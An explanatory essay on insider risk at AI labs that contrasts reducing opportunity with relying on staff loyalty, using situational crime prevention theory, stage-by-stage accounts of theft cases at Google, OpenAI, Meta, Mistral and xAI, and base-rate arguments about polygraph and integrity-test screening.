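# Reducing Opportunity or Relying on Loyalty: Insider Risk at AI Labs

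## What does it mean to reduce opportunity instead of relying on loyalty?

An insider is someone whose employer or client has given them legitimate access to premises, systems or information, and insider risk is the harm that insiders may cause. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, face a lot of this risk because hundreds of people at a lab, and thousands at the largest, work with material that rival companies, foreign intelligence services or reporters would like to see. Some of those people may steal it, and others may leak it to the press, the public or another outside party.

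A lab can rely on loyalty by trying to employ only loyal people, checking them before hiring, watching for trouble afterwards, and otherwise trusting them. It can instead reduce opportunity by arranging the work so that theft is hard, likely to be noticed, poorly rewarded and difficult to excuse, whoever tries it. This second approach comes from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that developed in the British Home Office (the interior ministry) in the 1970s, mostly through work on burglary, car theft and vandalism.

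### What an insider can take

An AI lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing power and skilled labour, but an insider can copy them with a file transfer, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Insiders can also steal algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods, code and findings that make training better or cheaper. They can take these in a file or memorize them. The third target is the lab's plans, which include anything from research priorities to the design of an unreleased product.

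Two cases from October 2026 show the range of information insiders may target. After OpenAI found a recorder hidden in a conference room, it said it had no indication that the employee it blamed had improperly accessed or removed "model weights, source code, or customer data" (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). The charge concerns the interception of oral communications, so the alleged target was conversation (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple denies the allegation and says its own review found no supporting evidence (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files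 to Personal Accounts*, 2026).

Unlike a stolen car, a stolen copy cannot be recovered. The original stays where it was, so the lab may not notice the theft. The thief can make more copies, and a court order has no effect on a server in a country that will not enforce it. A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot change the weights in a stolen copy of a model. It can only train another model, and the stolen one will still work. A rival that has understood a training method cannot be made to forget it, although stolen plans do go out of date. Because arrest and punishment recover so little, a lab has to do most of what it can about theft beforehand.

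### Explaining the thief and explaining the theft

For most of the twentieth century, criminologists explained crime by the criminal's upbringing, personality, poverty or bad company. In practice, this dispositional view means finding the bad people and keeping them out. Clarke's 2012 retrospective, *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, traces the view to the sociologist Edwin Sutherland, who wrote in 1947 that providing an opportunity was "perhaps the least important" way a situation contributes to crime. Embezzlement, an insider's crime, was one of the examples that changed Sutherland's mind, and he later took the claim back in a paper that went unpublished for years.

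An employer who holds the dispositional view relies on vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct before hiring or during employment. An employer who holds the situational view starts with the setting. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) argues that criminologists have confused explaining crime with explaining the criminal. Even someone strongly inclined to steal needs an opportunity, meaning the features of a setting that make a given crime possible, easy, safe, rewarding or excusable, and people with less inclination may steal if the opportunity is good enough. In Clarke's view, everyone has some probability of committing a crime, depending on their situation.

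Some of the early evidence came from institutions. Ronald Clarke, then a researcher at the Home Office, studied boys who ran away from training schools and found that the school's regime explained absconding better than the boys' personalities or backgrounds did. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. According to *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. Clarke has conceded that it is a considerable stretch from children's cheating to crime in general. Applying the finding to engineers is also a stretch, but it does cast doubt on attempts to sort a workforce into the honest and the dishonest.

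Situational prevention rests mainly on two theories. One is the rational choice perspective, which Clarke and Derek Cornish worked out in the 1980s. It treats a crime as a decision a person makes to gain something, such as money, status or excitement. The decision may be hasty and poorly informed. Felson and Clarke think that offenders attend mainly to what is immediate and obvious, such as the chance that someone will stop them on the spot, and much less to an eventual sentence. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, a training page for crime analysts, explains that offenders can do a lot to avoid being caught but little to avoid punishment once they are. Situational prevention therefore raises the risk of capture without changing the penalty. The theory also distinguishes the slow decision to become involved in some kind of crime from the quick decision to commit a particular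 one, which is the decision situational measures try to influence.

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, relies even less on psychology. It holds that a predatory crime happens when a likely offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian. A neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker can be a guardian just by being there, and the guardian is seldom a police officer. Crime can therefore rise with no increase in the number of criminals. Cohen and Felson attributed the growth of American burglary in the 1960s to more homes standing empty during the day and televisions becoming light enough to carry. At an AI lab, the offender and the target meet every working day because the job requires it, but the lab can change how easily the target can be moved and whether a guardian is present.

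### From the Home Office to the 25 techniques

Clarke and three colleagues set out the idea in *Crime as Opportunity* in 1976. An early reviewer compared it to "playing with one's toes" and predicted that it would not catch on. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) gave the field its name and argued against the conventional wisdom that physical measures only suppress an impulse that will come out later, perhaps in a more harmful form.

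In the mature definition, situational measures target a highly specific form of crime, change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders. Specificity matters because even variants of the same crime can call for different measures. In one British city, burglars after jewellery worked on foot in older streets near the centre, while burglars after televisions drove to newer suburbs, and the researchers who compared them recommended different measures for each. By the same reasoning, a lab should plan separately for copying weights, photographing a roadmap and recording a meeting, rather than for "insider theft" in general, because each act has different weak points. Criminologists write out each kind of act as a crime script, a sequence of stages, so that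 they can set a barrier at each stage.

Clarke's 1992 collection listed twelve techniques under three aims: raising the effort, raising the risks and reducing the rewards. The 1997 edition added four techniques for removing excuses. The psychologist Richard Wortley then objected that settings do more than permit crime, because crowding, frustration, peer pressure and orders from a boss can push people into offences they had not been considering. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (2003), Cornish and Clarke accepted part of this objection, added a fifth aim of reducing provocations, and expanded the list to 25 techniques, five under each aim. The list is still in use, and the College of Policing links to it in its current guidance for British police, *What is situational crime prevention?*

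The ordinary examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The lab examples mostly follow *A Framework of Opportunity-Reducing Techniques to Mitigate the Insider Threat* (Padayachee, 2015), which matches the techniques to computer security measures.

| Aim | Ordinary example | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks on cars | An egress limit: a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time |
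| Increase the risks | Two clerks in a convenience store | Two-party authorisation: no one can carry out a sensitive action without a second person's approval |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on merchandise | Encryption, so that a copied weights file is useless without the key |
| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues and polite service | A prompt and fair answer to an employee's grievance |
| Remove excuses | A signature on a customs declaration | A written rule, which leavers sign, on what they may keep |

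The categories overlap, and each measure is weaker than it looks in a table. Encryption, for example, does little to stop an insider who holds the key.

Not every aim works on every offender, either. Cornish and Clarke describe three types. The predatory offender arrives ready to offend and has no scruples to appeal to, so only effort, risk and reward matter. The mundane offender is an ordinary person with a conscience and something to lose, who steals small things from work or pads expenses when it seems excusable. A clear rule at the right moment may be enough to stop this person. The provoked offender reacts to pressure or mistreatment. At an AI lab, the three might be an engineer who sells weights to a foreign state, a leaver who copies a folder of code because "I wrote it", and an employee who goes to a reporter after managers brush off a complaint. Cornish and Clarke expected least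 from reducing provocations. They thought provocations mattered mainly in places people cannot easily leave, such as prisons, whereas an AI researcher can usually find another job.

### Displacement, and the gas that stopped killing people

Critics of reducing opportunity objected that a criminal who was blocked in one place would go to another. This is called displacement, and the crime can also move to another time, target, method, offence or offender. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the places or targets that a measure covers.

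The first studies offered support for both sides of the debate over whether blocking a crime merely displaces it to other targets. England made steering locks compulsory only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. Germany required them on all cars, old and new, and car theft dropped at once and stayed down. These results suggest that protecting only some targets encourages thieves to switch to the others.

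The case that criminologists cite most often concerns suicide, which is not a crime in the usual sense. In the 1950s British homes used gas made from coal, which contained a great deal of carbon monoxide. Felson and Clarke's figures for England and Wales show that 5,298 people killed themselves in 1958, 2,637 of them with domestic gas. Over the next two decades, to save money, suppliers changed first to gas made from oil and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. By 1977 gas suicides had fallen to 8 and total suicides to 3,944.

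Many people evidently did not find another way, even though suicide seems the most deeply motivated of acts. Felson and Clarke suggest that the alternatives took more preparation or resolve than using something already piped into the home.

The size of the net effect depends on the years compared. Clarke's retrospective gives a 35% fall in all suicides between 1958 and 1977, but the printed figures show a fall of about 26% for that period; 35% is the drop from the 1963 peak to the 1975 low. Clarke also understates displacement to other methods, saying there was little. Subtracting gas deaths from the totals shows that suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 in 1958 to 3,936 in 1977, nearly half as much as gas deaths fell. Displacement cannot explain the whole increase, because more than half of it had happened by 1963, when gas deaths had barely begun to decline. Counting from 1963,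 the rise in suicides by other methods offsets about a quarter of the fall in gas deaths.

Other researchers report the same mixture. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely, but also that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly so in some groups. Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, report that the rate of suicide by other methods in England and Wales was 1.28 times as high after the change as before. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975 but overall suicides fell by only 10%, so most of the gain was lost there. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, looked beyond gas. They examined 20 systematic reviews, 12 of which they rated critically low in quality, and found several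 ways of restricting means effective. For example, screen doors on railway platforms were associated with fewer suicides at those sites, with no evidence of a shift to other sites, though the studies were few.

So removing an easy means can prevent a determined act, sometimes on a large scale, though some people will still find another route. A lab can't count on a result like England's, where the new gas removed the opportunity from almost every home in the country and nobody was trying to restore it. A lab may face a paid spy who has several years to look for another route.

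### What defenders of vetting and trust hold

That spy is the best argument for looking at people as well as settings. Someone who has taken the job in order to steal will study the controls and wait, and the lab can be rid of them only by not hiring them or by finding them out and dismissing them. Defenders of vetting can also point out that a lab has to trust the people who run its controls, because somebody must issue the keys, read the logs and approve the exceptions.

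The argument for trust is that rules cover only what their writers foresaw. A loyal employee will report an odd request that no rule mentions, and will keep quiet over dinner, where there is no monitoring software. Researchers who trust each other also share half-finished results, which a lab depends on. Controls, meanwhile, affect everyone, and the great majority of a lab's staff are law-abiding. Clarke records a complaint from the political right that situational prevention "punishes" such people by reducing their freedom and privacy. Wortley warns, from research on prisons, that heavy-handed control can itself provoke the conduct it is meant to stop.

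Relying on loyalty requires a forecast of how someone will behave. Even an accurate check before hiring cannot account for the debts, grievance or rival's job offer that may come three years later. Clarke also claims that generally law-abiding people can start committing particular crimes if they regularly encounter easy opportunities, "especially in their occupations", though he admits that the evidence for this needs strengthening. Situational prevention does not require a forecast because it is directed at what Cornish and Clarke call an "unidentified offender".

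In practice, a lab can both reduce opportunity and screen for loyalty. Padayachee lists the screening of job applicants, as a way of deflecting offenders, under the first of the five aims, alongside the separation of duties. The list of good practice that Padayachee builds on, drawn from more than 700 real insider cases, also includes both hiring measures and limits on what privileged users can do. A lab might run a basic check on everyone, run a much deeper one on the few people who can approve a transfer of weights, and still require two of those few to agree. The measures also reinforce each other. Compartmentation, which limits each person to the information they need for their work, reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and a lab can vet twenty people far more thoroughly than two thousand.

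## What have insiders at AI companies taken, and how?

By 2009 criminologists had written crime scripts, which are stage-by-stage accounts of an offence, for cheque fraud, offences on public transport and the resale of stolen cars. That year two information security researchers applied the method to computer crime by employees. Their version suits AI labs because the offender in it already has a job, a pass and a password.

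### A script for an invoice fraud

The researchers applied a general nine-stage template to a fraud at a British local council, which a 1998 audit report had described. The council's invoice system gave different employees access to different parts, so getting a false invoice through required using several people's computers. The dishonest employee waited until everyone had left the office, then used the machines that colleagues had not locked.

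In the script's preparation stage, the employee got into the organisation. Entry took no effort because the employee was already authorised to be in the building. The precondition was an empty office. In three "instrumental" stages, the employee then reached colleagues' computers, opened the programs and created a false customer account. At the doing stage, the employee authorised fictitious invoices. The employee then closed the programs (the post-condition) and left the office (the exit).

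The division of access worked as intended, but colleagues undid it by walking away from unlocked screens. Anyone who looked only at the doing stage would miss this and blame the invoice system. The researchers suggested a redundant control for the unlocked screens, a time-out that locks an idle computer when its user forgets to. They also used the stages to work out that the offender had to understand the invoicing system, which the job taught, and know that colleagues left their computers unlocked.

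Whoever writes a script works backwards from a detected crime and fills the gaps with guesses, which is a weakness of the method. The researchers assumed, for instance, that the employee had joined the council to gain access. If the employee thought of the crime only after joining, the preparation stage contains nothing that an employer could have blocked.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

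Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In March 2024 a federal grand jury indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The details below come from the original indictment and the Department of Justice press release announcing it, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, so they are the prosecutors' account, not the jury's findings. The table merges the three instrumental stages into one, "setting up".

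| Stage | Reported act | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Took the job and signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct | Google had written rules, and they did not stop him |
| Entry | Received access to confidential information about data-centre hardware and software | None applied, because his work required the access |
| Setting up | Disguised confidential material before sending it out | Data loss prevention, software that looks for confidential files leaving a network, missed it |
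| Doing | Uploaded more than 500 files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 | No alert or limit ended the uploads |
| Post-condition | Worked with one technology company based in China and founded another while still at Google | Google did not know about the company he had founded |
| Exit | Let a colleague scan his badge at a Google entrance in December 2023 while he was in China | The badge made it look as if he was at work |

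Ding already had access to the files he took. He was one of the people who needed to know how the data centres operated, so compartmentation would have helped only if some of the 500 files lay outside his work. A limit on outgoing data might not have stopped him either, because 500 documents are tiny compared with the weights of a large model, and a cap that slows the copying of weights could still let the documents through. Preventing this kind of theft would require a system that checks the content of outgoing files, or a person who questions why they are being transferred.

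More than 21 months passed between Ding's first upload and his arrest, which left plenty of time to ask questions. According to the Department of Justice, the chief executive of a young Chinese company emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer in June 2022, about three weeks after the uploads began. Ding then spent almost five months in China, from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and joined fundraising meetings for the company. Potential investors heard that he owned a fifth of its stock. The uploads continued for five weeks after he returned. By the end of May he was running his own company, and in November he presented it to investors in Beijing.

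Checks before hiring could not have found the outside ties that prosecutors described, because the earliest dates from three years after Google hired Ding. Signed agreements did not stop him either, as he had signed two documents that forbade what he did.

The stolen files concerned chips and the software that assigns work to them, so the files would count as algorithmic secrets in a broad sense. The material that the Department of Justice described included no weights. In one document, Ding's company boasted of experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Some of that experience was presumably in Ding's memory, where monitoring software could not have detected it, but the files would have made the copying faster and more exact.

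### The recorder behind the television

In September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room. The company blames Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined in July 2025. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI* that he faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not stood trial, and the law presumes him innocent.

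Every act in the table below is an allegation. Most come from the criminal complaint, as the Department of Justice, Kanchwala and ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describe it. The searches about Saudi Arabia come from a court filing covered in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The flight comes from prosecutors' memo asking the court to keep him in jail, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

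| Stage | Reported act | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Asked internal tools about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations, and about which executives might meet Saudi ministers | The tools served an employee with no part in those meetings, though the queries later became evidence |
| Entry | Came into the building as an employee | None applied, because he worked there |
| Precondition | Was near the conference room about six times in September without authority to use it | Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed him, but the room had none |
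| Setting up | Researched recorders through a chatbot account linked to his spouse | An employer would not normally see a relative's account |
| Doing | Hid a recorder with encrypted contents behind the television on about 28 September | Staff found it on 30 September |
| Post-condition | Went into the room on 5 October and looked behind the television | A newly installed camera filmed him, and security staff found his bag elsewhere with a second recorder in it |
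| Exit | Planned to fly to Saudi Arabia on 12 October on a one-way ticket | The FBI arrested him on 9 October |

The investigation began when someone on OpenAI's staff found a device behind a television. The company says it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and then identified the employee. It put a camera in the room, which recorded the visit on 5 October. That footage does not establish how easy the room was to enter in September, because by October OpenAI had good reason to let the visitor in.

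The cameras elsewhere in the office and the internal tools' records were useful afterwards, but in the reported sequence of events, neither led anyone to the device. Organizations often record what people do without noticing it, and the internal tools make this problem worse. An employee who wanted to know where the executives would be once had to ask around, and a colleague might have wondered why. An employee who can ask software instead avoids that small risk of suspicion, unless the software also checks whether they should have the information.

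OpenAI may have taken longer than two days to discover that it was being recorded. Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, and that dozens of them captured OpenAI meetings or conversations "throughout September 2026", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises reporting by CNBC. A device installed on 28 September could not have made recordings in the first half of the month. If the prosecutors are right, the discovery ended weeks of recording, and either OpenAI misdated the installation or someone was recording in another way.

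Prosecutors also claim that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. At the time of the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. This does not contradict the prosecutors' claims, because the confidential files could have contained other material.

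### What the court has heard about Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors have said much more about Alfozan's foreign contacts than the charge requires. According to their memo, he frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative there. When this person wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly replied that he would wait for his stock to vest. Companies use vesting to retain employees, but if this account is right, it also kept someone who had decided to leave in a job with access to the company's secrets.

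The memo also mentioned a note headed "Riyadh tasks", which listed items such as finding an apartment. It also mentioned a flight that, according to ABC News, a Saudi military official booked and paid for after the arrest. Bot Mutiny adds that CNBC found Alfozan described as a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm. The firm also lists a prince as a partner, though nobody has accused him of anything.

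Much of this could have a less sinister explanation. An engineer may talk to people at home about a job, plan a move and take parental leave, which is what the October trip was supposed to be. In *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, Forlini (2026) reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", described the ticket as prepaid and said he was proud to work at OpenAI. None of this explains the recorder, but the contacts alone do not establish that he made recordings for a government.

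The court has moved towards the defence on this point. At a hearing on 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover a bond of any amount in full, and he initially treated Alfozan as likely to flee. That month the FBI was considering economic espionage charges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and orders to stay in Northern California, The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying that there was "no spy story" under discussion at that stage. Alfozan is to put up half the money, and three old friends are guaranteeing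 the rest.

In its motion for release, the defence claimed that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating and that many of the recordings involve "what may be trade secrets". Jury selection is due to start on 20 January 2027.

Whom he was working for matters less to a lab than to a court. The search that found the device and the camera that filmed the visit would have worked equally well against a foreign agent, a job-seeker gathering material for a new employer, or someone curious about what the executives said, so OpenAI did not have to determine his motive before it acted.

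Sources disagree about how well OpenAI was protected in general. Five people familiar with the company told reporters that staff had been warning its leaders about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some of the complaints concerned a shared code repository that let employees see projects unrelated to their work. AsiaOne reports that several former employees were not surprised by the recorder. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". The quick response after 30 September is evidence for that claim, though the alleged recordings from earlier in the month, if they exist, would support the critics.

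### When the weights themselves got out

Two older cases did involve model weights, and in both the copy escaped from people to whom the developer had given it.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a copy online for anyone to download. The researchers were not Meta's employees, so whoever leaked the files was an insider only in a loose sense. But once many people hold a copy, the script can be short. The leaker needed no buyer or escape plan, and the doing stage was a single upload.

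In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that closely resembled one made by the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mensch called this person "over-enthusiastic" and said the leaked model was a compressed, watermarked version of an old one. A watermark can help establish where a copy came from.

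Both companies had chosen to give these weights to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how a lab's staff would treat a model the lab meant to keep private. They are better evidence about customers and partners. However well a lab protects its own servers, the security of a copy on another organisation's server depends on that organisation.

A lawsuit by xAI, which makes the Grok models, is closer to what most employers fear. In August 2025, xAI sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material about xAI's technology before he left. The civil complaint gives only xAI's account. OpenAI has since made a similar allegation, which is contested, about an employee who went back to Apple.

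### Sorting the cases, and the ones nobody sees

| Case | Motive | Access | What was taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | A senior post and a company of his own | Granted for his work | More than 500 files about AI data centres |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (untried) | Unproven; prosecutors point to a job offer in Saudi Arabia | Allowed in the building, not in the room | Allegedly conversations and confidential files |
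| LLaMA, Meta | Unknown, but the leaker gave the files away | A copy meant for approved researchers | Weights |
| Mistral | Over-enthusiasm, according to Mensch | A customer's early copy | Weights, in compressed form |
| xAI engineer (alleged) | A job at a rival | Granted for his work | Confidential material about xAI's technology |

In these five cases, what people took seems related to why they took it. Those who allegedly planned to join or start another company went after know-how, which a competitor can use without outsiders noticing. Those who took model weights wanted everyone to have them. Stolen weights are harder to exploit openly because a product built on them may reveal the theft, while a stolen method for running a data centre better looks like good engineering. Five cases are far too few to establish a rule, and a government that wanted to run a model in secret would not need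 to release a product that might expose the theft.

Three of the five cases involve a job change that was planned, offered or completed. The weeks before a departure are therefore an obvious time to look more closely at what an employee is copying. At Google, that would have been too late, because Ding stayed in his job for months after the uploads stopped.

These insiders had different kinds of access. Ding and the xAI engineer allegedly took things their employers had allowed them to see. Alfozan was allowed in the building and allegedly used that access to reach a room he was not allowed to enter. Locks, cameras and sweeps for hidden devices are relevant to what he is accused of, but they would not have stopped Ding's uploads. Software that inspects outgoing files might have, though it cannot detect a recorder.

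How these cases came to light affects what they have in common. Public leaks are visible to everyone, but an employer sues only if it has noticed the loss and prefers a court case to keeping quiet. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Ding's went through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments run together to keep advanced technology from hostile states. When the government announced the arrest at OpenAI, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the protection of such technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", according to the Department of Justice. Foreign connections are therefore likely to be more common among the known cases than among all thefts, since an engineer who takes a training method from one American lab to another may never appear in a court file.

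The record also underrepresents safeguards that work. If an engineer tries to copy a folder, is blocked and gives up, there is usually nothing to prosecute, and the lab has no reason to tell anyone. Court files mostly cover barriers that failed or worked late, so they are useful for finding weak points but not for estimating how often barriers work.

The worst case for a lab would probably be a buyer secretly getting a copy of its current weights. Nobody would post the copy online, and the police would be unlikely to hear of the theft unless the lab noticed it first. The few known cases would therefore be unlikely to include such a theft even if one had happened.

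## How well does vetting identify people who will steal or leak?

Vetting combines checks with different purposes. An identity check confirms that the applicant is the person named on the passport. A background check compares the applicant's account of jobs, degrees and convictions with records and what referees say. Checks on finances and foreign ties are meant to reveal sources of pressure or temptation, such as heavy debts, unexplained income, a stake in a company abroad, or relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. An interviewer can ask about anything that looks odd. Some employers add a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, or an integrity test, a questionnaire about honesty and attitudes to theft. Under continuous evaluation, the employer repeats some of these checks throughout employment, often by searching court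 and credit records automatically.

Some of these checks establish facts, such as whether a degree is genuine, and others try to predict how a person will behave. The practices are based more on custom than on experiments, and *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) says many have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter commentary by the same two researchers, separates "pre-trust" measures, taken before an employer grants access, from "in-trust" measures, taken afterwards.

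### Why a good test flags mostly innocent people

When someone fails a test for spies, the chance that the person really is a spy depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of spies in the population before any testing. Statisticians call this chance the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the sensitivity (the share of spies who fail the test) and f is the false positive rate (the share of loyal people who fail it). When spies are rare, almost everyone who takes the test is loyal, so even a small f produces far more false alarms than there are spies.

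The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of how well polygraphs screen staff at the US Energy Department's laboratories and similar sites, gives the standard worked example. In it, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example compares two pass marks that an examiner could set.

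| | Pass mark set to catch most spies | Pass mark set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies (PPV) | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the pass mark that catches most spies, s is 0.8, b is 0.001 and f is 1,598 out of 9,990, or 0.16. The formula gives 0.0008 divided by 0.1606, which is 0.5%. Investigators would have to look into about 200 people for each spy they found, and they would miss two of the ten spies.

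With the other pass mark, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. The accuracy figure is misleading because so few employees are spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. The employer also learns almost nothing when someone passes, because the chance that the person is a spy falls only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

If a test caught eight of the ten spies, it could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal people for half of those who failed to be spies. Doctors often accept a crude first test because a more accurate one can follow it, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. If the polygraph were repeated, most of the people who failed twice would still be loyal. Even if the second result were independent of the first, about 262 people would fail both times, and only about six of them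 would be spies. In practice the results would be related, because a person whom the machine makes anxious once will probably be anxious again.

Nobody knows the base rate at an AI lab. Foreign governments may want its secrets badly enough to raise the rate above one in a thousand, but even at one in a hundred, about 95% of the people who failed the more sensitive version of the test would be innocent. People who fail are more likely to be guilty when the offence is more common, but labs most fear the rare offences. If one leaver in twenty took confidential files, about a fifth of those who failed a test with the same error rates would be guilty, which might justify asking them about it at the exit interview.

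### What polygraphs and questionnaires can measure

The example probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results, but its committee thought that accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower than in tests about specific incidents. The 57 studies the committee relied on all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. A question about a specific incident, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", has a clear answer. A screening examiner has to ask broader questions, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information?", and an honest person may be unsure what counts. With job applicants, the examiner must also infer future spying from past conduct such as drug use. The committee called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak". It found one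 field study that bore directly on the accuracy of screening before employment, and that study was flawed.

Trained spies can also prepare for the test. In 1985 Cuban intelligence gave practice polygraphs to Ana Montes, who later became the top analyst on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and passed secrets to Havana for 17 years. The committee could not establish how well such training works, but it warned that the people with the strongest reason to beat the test would also have the most help. The department was still using polygraphs six years later, when the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) discussed whether to narrow, expand or end the programme. The question has little practical relevance for American AI labs, because a 1988 federal law forbids most private employers to use lie detectors on applicants or staff, with a few exceptions.

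Integrity tests are cheap and legal in most of the United States, and psychologists have compared people's scores with their later behaviour at work. In 1993 Deniz Ones and two colleagues pooled 665 correlations and concluded that the tests predicted both job performance and misconduct well. After statistical corrections, the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings of performance was 0.41. Critics objected that much of the evidence was unpublished and came from companies that sell the tests.

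In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues analysed 104 studies, chosen under stricter rules, and estimated the correlation between test scores and misconduct at 0.32. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Self-reports may overstate the tests' accuracy, since someone who is frank on one questionnaire is likely to be frank on the next. Employers' records may understate it, since they omit misconduct the employer never noticed. A correlation of 0.15 means that scores account for about 2% of the variation in recorded misconduct. That could be useful to a shop that hires thousands of cashiers and expects some pilfering, but it is little help in finding the one person in a thousand who will steal or leak.

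Personality is not much help in identifying trade-secret thieves either. For *The prince of insiders*, Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) collected court documents on 86 cases of intellectual property theft, nearly all of them American. They asked ChatGPT-4 to rate the thieves' quoted words for Machiavellianism, a mixture of charm, cynicism and willingness to manipulate. The 29 cases with enough quotations to rate had an average score of 3.82, against 3.35 for the general population. The researchers concluded that a thief may look more like a charming star employee than a disgruntled one.

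Quotations in court files don't represent how people usually talk, and prosecutors have reason to choose the damning ones. Even if the difference is real and scores follow a normal distribution, a lab that rejected everyone who scored at or above the thieves' average would turn away about a quarter of all applicants and still hire half of the thieves. It would probably also lose some good managers.

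### When insiders turn

Most known insiders seem to have turned only after they were hired. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), examined insider acts in its Insider Data Collection Study. According to NPSA's *Personnel Security Maturity Model Guidance Booklet*, workers who had no malicious intent when they joined carried out 75% of those acts. Many had worked there for some years before using their access opportunistically.

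The 75% may include people whom an outsider recruited after they joined, so not all of them necessarily acted on their own initiative. The other quarter were not necessarily infiltrators, because researchers cannot always establish what someone intended when they joined. Martin and Mercer say only that deliberate infiltration is less common.

CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* says that the cases came from Britain and overseas, but neither document gives the number of cases. Known cases also probably understate infiltration, however many are collected, because a professionally trained infiltrator is harder to catch than an employee who acts on impulse. The percentage also counts acts without measuring the damage they did, and one well-placed infiltrator can do more harm than a dozen opportunists.

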